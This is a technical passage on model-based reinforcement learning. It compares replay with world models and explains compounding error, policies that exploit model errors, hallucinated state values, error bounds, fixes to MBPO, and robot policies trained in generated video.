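Replay also lets an agent learn more from old data, and its records contain no false predictions. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) argues that replay can often replace a learned model. In a deterministic environment, a perfect model that predicts single steps only from states and actions the agent has already recorded would reproduce the records exactly. An imperfect model used in the same way should do no better than replay. When the researchers repeated the 47-cell maze experiment with neural networks, extra replay helped about as much as extra imagined steps.

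They then tested the argument on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a system that trained its policy only on a world model's predictions, had learned to play fairly well from about 100,000 real interactions per game, or two hours of play. It had appeared to need far less data than Rainbow DQN, an improved DQN that uses replay, but that comparison used Rainbow settings designed for 50 million interactions.

The researchers made Rainbow train after every interaction instead of every fourth one, and start replaying much earlier. They also included 20 steps of real rewards in each target instead of 3. The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It did better than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games, although it trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones.

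Holland and colleagues had already found that even a perfect model may add little. They gave a DQN an exact copy of each of six Atari games to use as its model. After every real step, the agent simulated one step from each of 100 recorded states. Another DQN had no model but trained just as many times on its real experience. The perfect model gave little advantage over this second DQN in five of the six games.

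Mixing replay and imagination can also make learning unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues show this with an example that has two states, A and B, and a network with a single weight w. The network values A at w and B at 2w. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be A or B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average target is therefore 0.99 × 1.5w, or 1.485w.

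If w is positive, this target is above A's value, so training on A raises the weight. The target is below B's value, so training on B lowers the weight, and by more. The weight shrinks to 0 when the agent trains on both states equally often, but grows without limit when it trains only on A. A world model can create this situation by predicting moves from recorded states to states that are not in the record, because the agent then uses the values of those unrecorded states but never corrects them.

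### When a model still helps

NeurIPS (2019), which published the argument for replay, praised the paper but cautioned against drawing overly general conclusions. The argument applies mainly to models that predict one step from familiar states, and models can do more than that.

Imagined experience can continue for many steps. Holland and colleagues kept the total number of simulated steps the same but arranged them in fewer, longer rollouts, such as 10 rollouts of 10 steps instead of 100 single steps. With a perfect model, this helped in every game. The agent approached the scores of a DQN trained on 100 times as much real experience, because longer rollouts took it to situations that were not yet in its record.

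With learned models, errors built up along the rollout, and rollouts of medium length usually worked best. Imagined practice did not help in Space Invaders because the model often failed to predict the bullets, which are small and contribute little to the image error. When the agent had to learn its model while playing, imagined practice consistently beat extra replay in three of the six games.

Dreamer's 16-step rollouts fit this pattern. Hafner and colleagues report that, on the same 26 Atari games with two hours of play, DreamerV3 did better than SimPLe and a strong method without a world model. EfficientZero, which also searches ahead before each move, still held the record. Replay's earlier success therefore did not reflect a general limit of world models, though the systems differ in too many other ways for the scores to show how much of the improvement comes from imagined experience.

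A model can also plan from the agent's current situation, which replay usually cannot do because that exact situation has rarely occurred. In a small world with four rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues found that the further ahead an agent searched, the fewer steps it took to reach its goal. Mistakes are less harmful here because, as with Plan2Explore, acting on a wrong prediction produces the real experience that corrects it.

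Models can also run backwards, predicting which state and action might have led to a recorded state. A wrong forward prediction makes the agent give a real state the wrong value, while a wrong backward prediction may only change the value of a state that never occurs, which is probably harmless. In the four rooms, agents learned faster with a backward model than with a forward one. When moves always had the same result, the backward model kept up with replay early in training but ended slightly behind.

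Finally, a world model can learn from data that Q-learning cannot use. Plan2Explore explored without any task reward and later learned new tasks inside its model. Dreamer 4 could learn from video without a record of the player's actions. In one test, Hafner and colleagues gave it all 2,541 hours of video but the actions for only 100 hours. It gained 85% or 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of image accuracy. In another test, it had actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, but it gained 76% to 80% of the benefit in two very different regions for which it had only video.

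## How errors in imagined experience mislead the learner

Unlike replay, a world model can produce a step that could never happen, and the learner trains on it as if it were real. Sometimes this only wastes a few updates, but it can also leave the learner worse than if it had never used a model.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

Only the first prediction in a rollout starts from a real state. Each later prediction starts from the one before it, so it carries forward the earlier errors and adds its own. Researchers call this compounding error.

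Suppose the model's prediction for a single step is never off by more than ε. Suppose also that one step of the real environment turns a difference of d between two states into a difference of at most L × d. If eₖ is the error after k steps, then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε

because the environment stretches or shrinks the old error and the model adds a new one. A rollout that starts with no error therefore satisfies

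eₖ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for a model and an environment that receive the same actions. The table shows the largest error the bound allows when a single step is off by at most 1 cm. Dreamer's rollouts are sixteen steps long.

| Environment | After 5 steps | After 16 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5, such as a marble settling in a bowl | 1.9 cm | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
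| L = 1, such as a trolley rolling at a steady speed | 5 cm | 16 cm | 50 cm |
| L = 1.2, such as a pencil balanced on its point | 7.4 cm | 87 cm | 455 m |

The last figure shows only that the bound is no longer useful for the pencil. All the figures are worst cases, since errors in random directions partly cancel. But the bound also assumes that the one-step error stays below ε in every state along the rollout, including states absent from the recordings. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) concludes that training a model on single steps controls the errors of a long rollout only indirectly.

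A model that looks accurate can still mislead the learner. Holland and colleagues used a network design that can predict convincing Atari images for hundreds of steps. Yet in the game Asterix, an agent that practised in the learned model did worse with 50-step rollouts than with 10-step ones. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that several remedies reduce compounding error but none removes it.

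### Policies that exploit the model

Errors can compound under any policy, even a fixed one. Training adds another problem because it searches for policies with high predicted reward, and the prediction can be high either because the policy is good or because the model overestimates its reward.

Suppose 1,000 policies are all really worth 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the policy that looks best will typically appear to be worth about 13, and a search over more policies will typically find an even larger error. The result is model exploitation, in which a policy does well in the world model because of the model's errors but does badly in reality.

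The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent plays a scenario from the video game Doom, where it has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The world model learned from 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. It predicted the next image in compressed form and whether the agent would die. A controller with only 1,088 weights then trained entirely inside the model.

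In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting during some rollouts. It could also make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving in a particular way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the model's internal memory as an input, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a favourable state.

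The model predicted a range of possible next images and drew one at random. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the draw was. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
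| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random scores about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores did no better than chance. Anyone who chose a controller by its imagined score would have picked the worst of the five. The researchers found that 1.15 was the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game.

The lowest temperature, 0.10, caused a slightly different failure from the vanishing fireballs. The model almost always drew the most likely next image, and the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. Nearly any behaviour survived, so the controller did not have to find a flaw in the model. It learned nothing about dodging because dodging brought no extra reward.

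More randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but it also made the imagined game harder than the real one, with fireballs that moved erratically and deaths with no visible cause. At a temperature of 1.15, scores in the real game varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556. At 1.30 the standard deviation fell to 139, as the agent learned a safer style of play with a lower average score.

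### Values from states that do not exist

A long rollout is not necessary for serious harm. One wrong step is enough if it leads to a state with a misleading value.

*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "hallucinated states" for states that a model generates but the environment does not contain. Q-learning moves the value of a real state towards the value of the state that follows it. If that next state is impossible, the agent can never visit it to correct its value. The value is therefore arbitrary, set by the value network's starting weights and by how the network generalises from other states, and Q-learning passes the error on to the values of real states.

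The example environment, Borderworld, is a square room with a goal in the middle and a wall around the edge. In most of the room, moving west reduces the agent's first coordinate by one. A network that learns this rule may also apply it at the western edge and predict that the agent steps into the wall.

Suppose every value starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A cell ten steps from the goal has a true value of about 0.39. If that cell is beside the wall, the imagined step into the wall has a target of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so walking into the wall looks more than twice as good as walking to the goal. Real attempts lower this estimate, but the next imagined step raises it again.

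In a revised version of the work, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2024), Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues tested this in a room of 42 by 42 cells. They took a perfect model, added only the error at the wall, and started all values at 1. They then compared five ways of using the model over 250,000 steps.

The three methods that updated the values of real states towards those of imagined states improved slightly and then stalled. The agents' value maps showed high numbers in the cells along the wall, although the only real reward was in the middle of the room. The two methods that updated values only towards those of real states collected far more reward. With some of the failing methods, imagined steps from the wall back into the room lowered the wall's values, but too slowly to prevent the damage.

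The researchers had planted both the error and the high starting values, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how common it is. They therefore repeated the comparison on three standard tasks, with models learned from 100,000 recorded steps and with random starting values. In two of the tasks, catching falling objects and crossing a field with puddles, the three methods that had failed in Borderworld also did worse than plain Q-learning. These methods add imagined updates to Q-learning, so the imagined updates must have done harm.

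In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, two of those three methods beat Q-learning. One of the methods that had succeeded in Borderworld did worse than Q-learning in the field with puddles, probably because it passed rewards back through the states too slowly. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody measured how many of the imagined states were impossible.

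Real states that the agent rarely visits can cause the same harm. Their values are almost as arbitrary because the agent has had too little experience to correct them.

### When the policy outgrows the model's data

A world model learns from recordings of earlier policies, and training then changes the policy. The new policy may mostly visit states that rarely appear in the recordings, even if it is not exploiting a flaw in the model.

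A model's measured accuracy is an average over the states in its test data. A driving model might be right everywhere except on icy bends, which make up 1% of the recorded driving. Its measured accuracy would be 99%. If the learner then found a route that looked faster but spent 40% of its time on icy bends, the model's accuracy along that route would be only 60%. A new test on the old recordings would still give 99%, because the model has not changed.

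A world model makes errors about states missing from its training data, much as a passive learner makes extrapolation errors about actions missing from its data. Ha and Schmidhuber connect this problem with exploitation, because the policies that exploit a model's errors usually reach states far from its training data, where it is most likely to be wrong. Random play gave them adequate recordings for their simple game, but they expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds of collecting data, retraining the model and retraining the policy. In a game with locked doors, for example, a beginner who acts at random never gets past the first one, so the recordings contain nothing about the rooms behind it.

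Retraining the model does not always solve the problem. Aminmansour and colleagues let the models in their three standard tasks keep learning during training and saw broadly similar failures. Corrections take time, and the agent acts on the old errors in the meantime. The researchers also suggest that as a model becomes more accurate in one region, it may become less accurate in another.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that last

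As with Plan2Explore's predictions of novelty, an agent soon discovers where its model overestimates reward, because it goes there to collect the reward. If the model underestimates the reward somewhere, the agent stays away and may not discover the error.

In Sutton's blocking maze, a barrier separates the start from the goal, with a short path around its right end. After 1,000 steps, the short path closes and a longer one opens on the left. A Dyna-Q agent's model still contains the short path, which is an optimistic error. The agent keeps heading for the closed gap and collects no reward for a while, but each failed attempt corrects the model, and the agent eventually finds the new path.

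In the shortcut maze, the only path at first runs around the left end of a wall. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opens on the right, and the old one remains open. The model is pessimistic because it still has a wall where the gap is. The Dyna-Q agent never switched to the shortcut. Extra planning made a switch less likely, since every imagined update strengthened the agent's preference for the old path.

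Occasional random actions are unlikely to reveal the gap. If the agent explores 10% of the time and has four actions, it has a 2.5% chance of taking any particular exploratory action at each step. If the detour needs five such actions in a row, the chance of taking it is about one in 100 million per attempt.

Dyna-Q+, a variant of Dyna-Q, deals with this by making the model deliberately optimistic about anything the agent has not tried recently. In an imagined step, it replaces the predicted reward r with

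r + κ√τ

where τ is the number of real steps since the agent last took that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. Because the bonus appears in imagined steps, its effect spreads back through the values like that of any other reward. The agent can therefore plan a long walk to test one neglected action. Dyna-Q+ also includes actions that the agent has never tried, which it initially assumes lead back to the same state with no reward.

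The Dyna-Q+ agent found the shortcut, and it also did better than Dyna-Q in both phases of the blocking maze. However, it never stops checking for changes. Its lead over Dyna-Q shrank slightly during the first part of the shortcut experiment, probably because it kept testing walls after both agents had found the best available route.

Pessimistic errors also affect learned networks. Holland and colleagues warn that mistakes early in training can keep an agent away from the states where they occur. Aminmansour and colleagues make the same point about hallucinated values. A falsely high value leads the agent to a state where the model can improve, but a falsely low one keeps the agent from going there.

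An optimistic error gets corrected only if the agent acts in the real environment during training and the model learns from the result. The Doom controller trained entirely inside its model, so nothing exposed the vanishing fireballs until the final test. An agent that learns only from recordings, like Dreamer 4, has the same weakness. Testing an error in the real environment can also destroy the agent, as when a robot drives off an edge because its model predicted a bridge there.

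### How much reward a given error can cost

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a bound on the difference between the total reward a policy earns in a world model and in reality. It treats errors about rewards and errors about the next state separately:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] ε_rew + [γ L_r (1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π)))] ε_dyn

Here J is the policy's discounted total reward in reality, and Ĵ is its discounted total reward in the model. ε_rew is the largest error in any predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest error in any predicted next state. L_f limits how much a difference in state or action can grow in one step, L_r limits how much it can change the reward, and L_π limits how much a difference in state can change the policy's action.

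With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5, L_r = 1 and L_π = 1, the reward error has a coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10. The coefficient of the dynamics error is

(0.9 × 1 × 2) / (0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 2)) = 1.8 / 0.01 = 180

A wrong reward counts once, at the step where it occurs, and the discounted sum of such errors over all steps is at most 10 times the largest one. A wrong state also affects everything that follows, because it changes the next reward, action and state. This is why the factor (1 + L_π) appears twice. If both errors are at most 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9. A gap of 1.9 is substantial, since the total cannot exceed 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

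The model's estimate may be 1.9 too high for the policy that looks best and 1.9 too low for the one that really is best. The policy chosen in the model can therefore be up to 3.8 worse than the best one, which is twice the possible error for a single policy.

The bound is very sensitive to L_f. Raising L_f from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the dynamics coefficient from 180 to 1,800. At 0.6, γ L_f (1 + L_π) is more than 1 and the bound no longer applies. Timor and colleagues leave that case open.

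The formula held in all 525 tested combinations of environment, policy and faulty model, none of which involved randomness. In the median case, its bound was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. In a few cases the gap came within 0.1% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 would not be safe. The formula also requires the largest error over all states and actions, while developers normally measure the average error on recorded data. A policy that exploits the model steers toward states and actions where the error is higher than that average.

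Errors about the next state are also harder to reduce than errors about the reward. Timor and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data from a small simulated environment. By their fitted curves, doubling the data cut the average squared error of the reward network by almost half, but that of the dynamics network by only about 7%. Some difference is expected because a reward is a single number and a state consists of many, but its size depends on the environment and the networks.

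### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

Some errors in the predicted reward do little harm. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them, with each update averaged over many rollouts. They prove that random errors with an average of zero don't change the expected update. These errors only make individual updates less precise, and using more rollouts reduces this effect.

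If random errors in a route's total reward have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 rollouts is typically off by about 0.1, and the average over 10,000 by about 0.01. But if the reward network always overestimates one route's total reward by 0.2, the average is still 0.2 too high after a million rollouts, and the learner will prefer that route to any other that is less than 0.2 better.

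Bias matters only when it favours some behaviour over others. In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding 0.2 to every reward would not change any of the learner's decisions.

The result on noise assumes that each error is independent of the preceding states and actions. This assumption fits a tired human judge who sometimes scores too high and sometimes too low. It fits a trained reward network less well, because the network repeats the same error whenever it receives the same input. Most of the network's errors therefore probably act as bias, which more imagined experience will not remove.

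### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

Bounds on lost reward measure how far a model's estimates are from the truth. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks instead whether the model ranks policies correctly. It defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

This means π is better in reality, but π′ looks better in the model. The rewards are correct, and the model is wrong only about what follows each action.

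A model can rank policies correctly even when its estimates of their total reward are badly wrong. For example, a model that predicts half the true total for every policy still puts them in the right order. Small errors can also reverse a ranking when two policies are close in value. If the policies are really worth 10 and 9.9, and the model rates them at 9.8 and 9.85, neither estimate is off by more than 0.2, but the model ranks the worse policy higher.

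The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, a model that is wrong about the next state is always exploitable unless the policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality, or all the policies receive the same reward in either the model or reality. The Doom model at its lowest temperature comes close to the second exception, since nearly every policy in it survives to the end.

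The proof considers small changes to a policy. Suppose that raising one action probability by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the real total and 0.01 to the model's, while raising a second by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the real total and 0.03 to the model's. Raising the first by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 then increases the real total by 0.01 but decreases the model's by 0.05, so the old and new policies form an exploitable pair. A similar combination exists wherever the direction of fastest improvement in the model differs from the one in reality. No such combination exists only if the two directions agree at every policy, and the paper proves that the rankings are then identical.

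The theorem still holds if we keep only good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best one, or only policies that choose their actions almost without randomness. Finite lists of policies are harder to analyse. An earlier theorem about faulty reward functions guarantees that, apart from a degenerate case, every finite list has some imperfect reward function that never reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions do not guarantee such a world model. It is not known which conditions would be enough.

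The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. It does not establish how large the loss is or whether training will ever find the reversed pair. A reversal that lowers the score by a millionth of a point counts as much as one that ruins the policy. By this definition, almost every learned model is exploitable, including the ones that trained successful agents, so calling a model exploitable does not show whether it is useful or dangerous.

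### How far ahead a model can safely plan

The paper therefore adds a version that ignores small reversals. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round, and the gap between them is more than ε both in the model and in reality. Let δ be the largest difference, in any situation, between the probability that the model gives to some set of next states and the true probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as

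1/(1 − γ) ≤ H, where H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent's rewards still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The paper calls H the safe horizon.

If the largest acceptable reversal is 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 then raises the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101, so a model that is 100 times more accurate can safely plan about 9 times further ahead.

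Roughly, the largest possible reversal is δ times the square of the effective horizon. With δ = 0.001, that is 0.1 out of a maximum total of 10 when γ = 0.9, but 10 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. The horizon is squared because a longer one gives errors more time to accumulate and gives each error more later rewards to affect.

Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 at that horizon would require δ to be below about 1 in 110,000 in every possible situation. Any learned model of Minecraft is very unlikely to be that accurate, yet Dreamer's agents play reasonably well. The formula is exact for the worst possible pair of environment and model, and model errors probably do much less harm in ordinary environments.

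Planning over a shorter horizon limits the damage from a poor model, but it also makes distant rewards almost worthless to the agent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1/30,000 as much as an immediate one, so the agent would have almost no reason to start looking for a diamond.

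## Methods for keeping imagined experience reliable

An agent with a poor model can still optimize for distant rewards if it changes how it uses the model. For example, it can imagine only a few steps at a time, ignore predictions that look doubtful, or retrain the model as the policy changes.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which many later systems build on. MBPO's world model is an ensemble of seven networks, much like the five in Plan2Explore. Each network is trained on a different random sample of the real data and predicts an average and a spread for the next state and the reward. The spread represents randomness in the outcome. MBPO picks one of the networks at random for each imagined step, so a policy cannot easily exploit the flaws of any single network.

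Training has four operations:

1. Train the ensemble on all the real experience collected so far.
2. Take one action in the real environment and record the result.
3. Pick 400 recorded states at random. From each one, let the current policy act inside the model for k steps, and store these imagined steps.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined steps, using soft actor-critic (SAC).

Operations 2 to 4 repeat many times before the ensemble trains again. The published algorithm updates the policy on imagined steps alone. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) later tested a version that mixes in real steps, which make up 5% of each batch.

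Even with k = 1, this differs from replay because the action comes from the current policy instead of the record. If the record only shows the car braking at a certain bend, the model can still predict the result of swerving.

### How long a rollout should be

Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how far the imagined total reward can exceed the real one. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m′ be the model's average error in the situations that the current policy reaches. Both lie between 0 and 1. For rollouts of k steps, the limit simplifies to

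real total ≥ imagined total − [2r_max/(1 − γ)] × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′]

where r_max is the largest possible reward. The term with ε_π shrinks as k grows. Rollouts start in states that an older policy reached, and a longer rollout gives the current policy more time to get to states of its own. The term with ε_m′ grows because every imagined step adds model error.

Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps lowers the ε_π term by γᵏε_π and raises the ε_m′ term by ε_m′. Even one imagined step therefore improves the guarantee only if ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 69 steps if ε_m′ is half of ε_π, and 11 steps if it is 90% of ε_π.

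Developers usually know only ε_m, the model's error on data from earlier policies. Without any assumption about how well the model generalises, the proof has to allow for an error of ε_m + 2ε_π under the new policy. Each imagined step then adds at least 2ε_π to the error bound and removes at most ε_π, so the best rollout length is zero, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge. Taken literally, their worst-case analysis always favours real off-policy data over imagined data, so it can't justify using a model.

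They justify short rollouts with a measurement instead. They trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and tracked the model's error. The error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data. With enough data, ε_m′ may be small enough for short rollouts to help, depending on the task.

### What MBPO gained

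On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the score that SAC reached after 3 million. It learned to control a one-legged hopping robot from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time movement, and a two-legged walking robot from 40 minutes.

MBPO also makes far more updates per real step than SAC normally does, but the extra updates seem to explain little of its gain on the hopping task. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC a similar number of updates without a model on that task, it learned only slightly faster than before. In the Atari comparison, however, extra replay had been enough to overtake a world model.

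In tests on the same task, short rollouts worked better than long ones. The best schedule increased the length from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of 1 step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, even though the researchers judged the model accurate enough for that length. At 500 steps, the model's predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

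The researchers also checked whether policies exploited errors in the model. On the hopping task, a policy's total reward in the model closely followed its total in the real environment. Across all the tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real reward, whereas the Doom agent's model had overestimated it.

### Failure on similar tasks

All these results came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated robots. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried MBPO on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and uses the same physics software. They wrote a faster version of MBPO with one-step rollouts, confirmed that it matched the original on six Gym tasks, and then ran it on the new tasks with the same settings.

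MBPO learned as fast as SAC on some tasks and more slowly on others. On six tasks by the paper's count, or seven by a later paper's, it never did better than a random policy. SAC learned on these tasks, and the two methods differ only in MBPO's use of imagined data.

The researchers tested several explanations:

- **Too much imagined data.** They varied its share of each batch on two of the failing tasks. More imagined data gave worse results on both. When a humanoid robot had to stand up, even a small share did severe damage.
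- **Poor settings.** They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs, including larger networks and more frequent retraining. Some reduced the model's error, but none produced a consistently better policy.
- **An inaccurate model.** They let the real simulator supply the imagined steps, so that every prediction was correct. MBPO then learned on tasks where it had previously failed, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.
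- **Networks that had lost the ability to learn.** Restarting the policy and value networks at intervals helped on three tasks. SAC with the same restarts did better still on most tasks.

A second method, which uses a different base algorithm and a model that predicts compressed states, failed in much the same way. But Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3 performs very well on the DeepMind tasks, so the problem does not affect every agent that learns from imagined experience.

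### Two faults in the model

In their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) found much of the cause. The difficulty was that a bad model leads to a bad policy, which then collects bad data for the model. They broke this circle by training the model on recordings of a successful SAC agent, released to it gradually. On the humanoid standing task, the model still predicted rewards close to zero, although the recordings contained much higher ones.

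MBPO's networks predict the state and the reward together, and training reduces the combined error. Rewards in the DeepMind tasks lie between 0 and 1, while some state values can be much larger. In a simplified example where the combined error is a sum of squares, a joint speed that is off by 10 adds 100 to the error, while a reward that is off by 0.8 adds 0.64. Improving the speed prediction can then reduce the combined error far more than improving the reward prediction.

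Because 95% of each batch was imagined, the value network learned to assign low values to almost all actions. Pessimistic errors like this tend to persist.

The researchers rescaled the states and rewards to similar ranges. The reward predictions became accurate, and MBPO did better than a random policy on the standing task for the first time, though it still did worse than SAC.

The other fault was that the model predicted the change from one state to the next instead of the next state. This is common practice, since a state usually changes little from one moment to the next. On the standing task, however, the networks' predicted spread was much larger than on a Gym walking task, which made the imagined steps unreliable. Predicting the next state directly reduced the spread.

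Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tested every combination of the two changes on all seven failing tasks. Rescaling alone helped modestly, and direct prediction alone hardly helped. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and kept its good results in Gym.

The two tasks that still failed both use a hopping robot. One likely reason is the robot's touch sensor, whose reading changes abruptly when the foot lands. The networks predict a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes, which fits abrupt changes poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired method matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. MBPO had performed worse than SAC with this robot even when given a perfect model, so better predictions alone may not be enough.

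Short rollouts limit how far errors compound, but they could not have prevented these failures because the reward was already wrong at the first imagined step.

### Filters that rely on the model's confidence

Another safeguard is to use the model only where it seems reliable. With an ensemble, the usual measure of reliability is the disagreement u among its networks, which an agent can use in several ways.

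MACURA, a descendant of MBPO from 2024, ends a rollout when u passes a threshold. Rollouts can therefore continue for longer where the networks agree and stop early elsewhere. M2AC, from 2020, ranks a batch of imagined steps by u and keeps only the least doubtful ones. It also lowers their rewards, replacing the predicted reward r with

r − αu

where α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose M2AC generates ten steps and keeps five. If one of these has a predicted reward of 1 and a disagreement of 0.2, then with α = 0.5 the learner receives 0.9. The penalty makes the policy avoid places where the model is unsure, even if their predicted rewards are high.

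M2AC always keeps the same proportion of each batch, so if every prediction is bad, it still keeps the ones with the least disagreement, whereas MACURA can reject a whole batch.

In their follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried MACURA and M2AC on the humanoid standing task. With the original model, neither did better than a random policy, but both learned once the model had the two repairs. The filters missed the fault because all the networks made the same error. If the true reward is 0.9 and all seven networks predict about 0.02, their predictions barely differ. MACURA compares only predictions of the next state, so it would miss a wrong reward even if the reward predictions differed. M2AC's penalty lowers rewards, which can't help when they are already too low. Plan2Explore would also miss an error that all its networks share.

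This was a narrow test, with one task, one-step rollouts and little tuning. MACURA's threshold was five times the 95th percentile of u at the first step of a rollout. In a long rollout, u can exceed that threshold as errors build up, but very few one-step predictions would, so the filter probably rejected almost nothing. The result is good evidence that confidence filters can miss an error that all the networks share, but we can't tell much from it about how well they limit compounding errors, which is their main purpose.

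### Robot policies trained in generated video

Several 2026 systems apply these ideas to robots that learn from camera images. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. It usually starts by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, but this takes many attempts, and a person often has to supervise the robot and reset the scene after each one.

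A video world model can replace most of a robot's real-world practice attempts. It takes the robot's planned movements and generates the images that the camera would record. Another network then classifies the attempt as a success or failure from those images. If the video wrongly shows the gripper lifting a banana, the policy earns a reward for movements that would have missed it. Researchers call such false predictions hallucinations.

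In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built their world model from a video generator with about 5 billion weights. The model generates a few frames at a time from the planned movements, the four latest frames and the first frame of the episode. The first frame keeps the layout of the scene from drifting. During training, they added slight noise to the recent frames so that the model would learn to cope with imperfections in its own output.

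They also changed how the policy uses the model. Some rollouts start from a recorded moment shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, rather than at the beginning of the task. Like MBPO's short rollouts, this leaves less time for errors to build up before that point. The researchers also pause halfway through training to record new episodes with the improved policy and retrain the model on them. The policy learns by comparing a group of attempts from the same start and making the better ones more likely.

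WoVR was tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The policy began with one demonstration per task and an average success rate of 40.5%. Every method could use 2,500 episodes from the actual simulator for each group of ten tasks. Reinforcement learning directly on those episodes raised the rate to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model, reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve the success rate, while WoVR raised it from 13.8% to 35.8%.

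Further runs on two groups of tasks separated the effects of the safeguards.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| Model trained on 1,500 episodes from the original policy | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 2,500 episodes from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,000 of the 2,500 episodes from the improved policy, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 79.7% |
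| The full method | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 episodes from the original policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. As in the tandem experiments, the learner benefited more from data on its own current behaviour. Starting some rollouts near key moments added 2.8 points. Most of the improvement, however, came before the model was refreshed.

In the training curves, success inside the model kept rising before the refresh while success in the actual simulator lagged behind, which is the usual sign of model exploitation. The two were closer after the refresh.

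Jiang and colleagues then tested two real robot arms on three tasks each, with 30 trials per task. On the more precise arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the less precise one, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9%.

### Discounting doubtful successes

A filter can learn from real outcomes instead of relying on the model's own confidence. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to score how far a generated clip is likely to depart from reality. To produce its training data, they generated clips from recorded robot movements and compared them with real footage of the same movements. They compared appearance, depth and motion, and also included a measure of image quality.

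During imagined practice, no real footage exists, so the scorer has to judge from the clip, the planned movements and two reference images. Its score H runs from 0 to 1, and the policy receives

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

where R is the original reward. With α = 0.3, a success with a score of 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.
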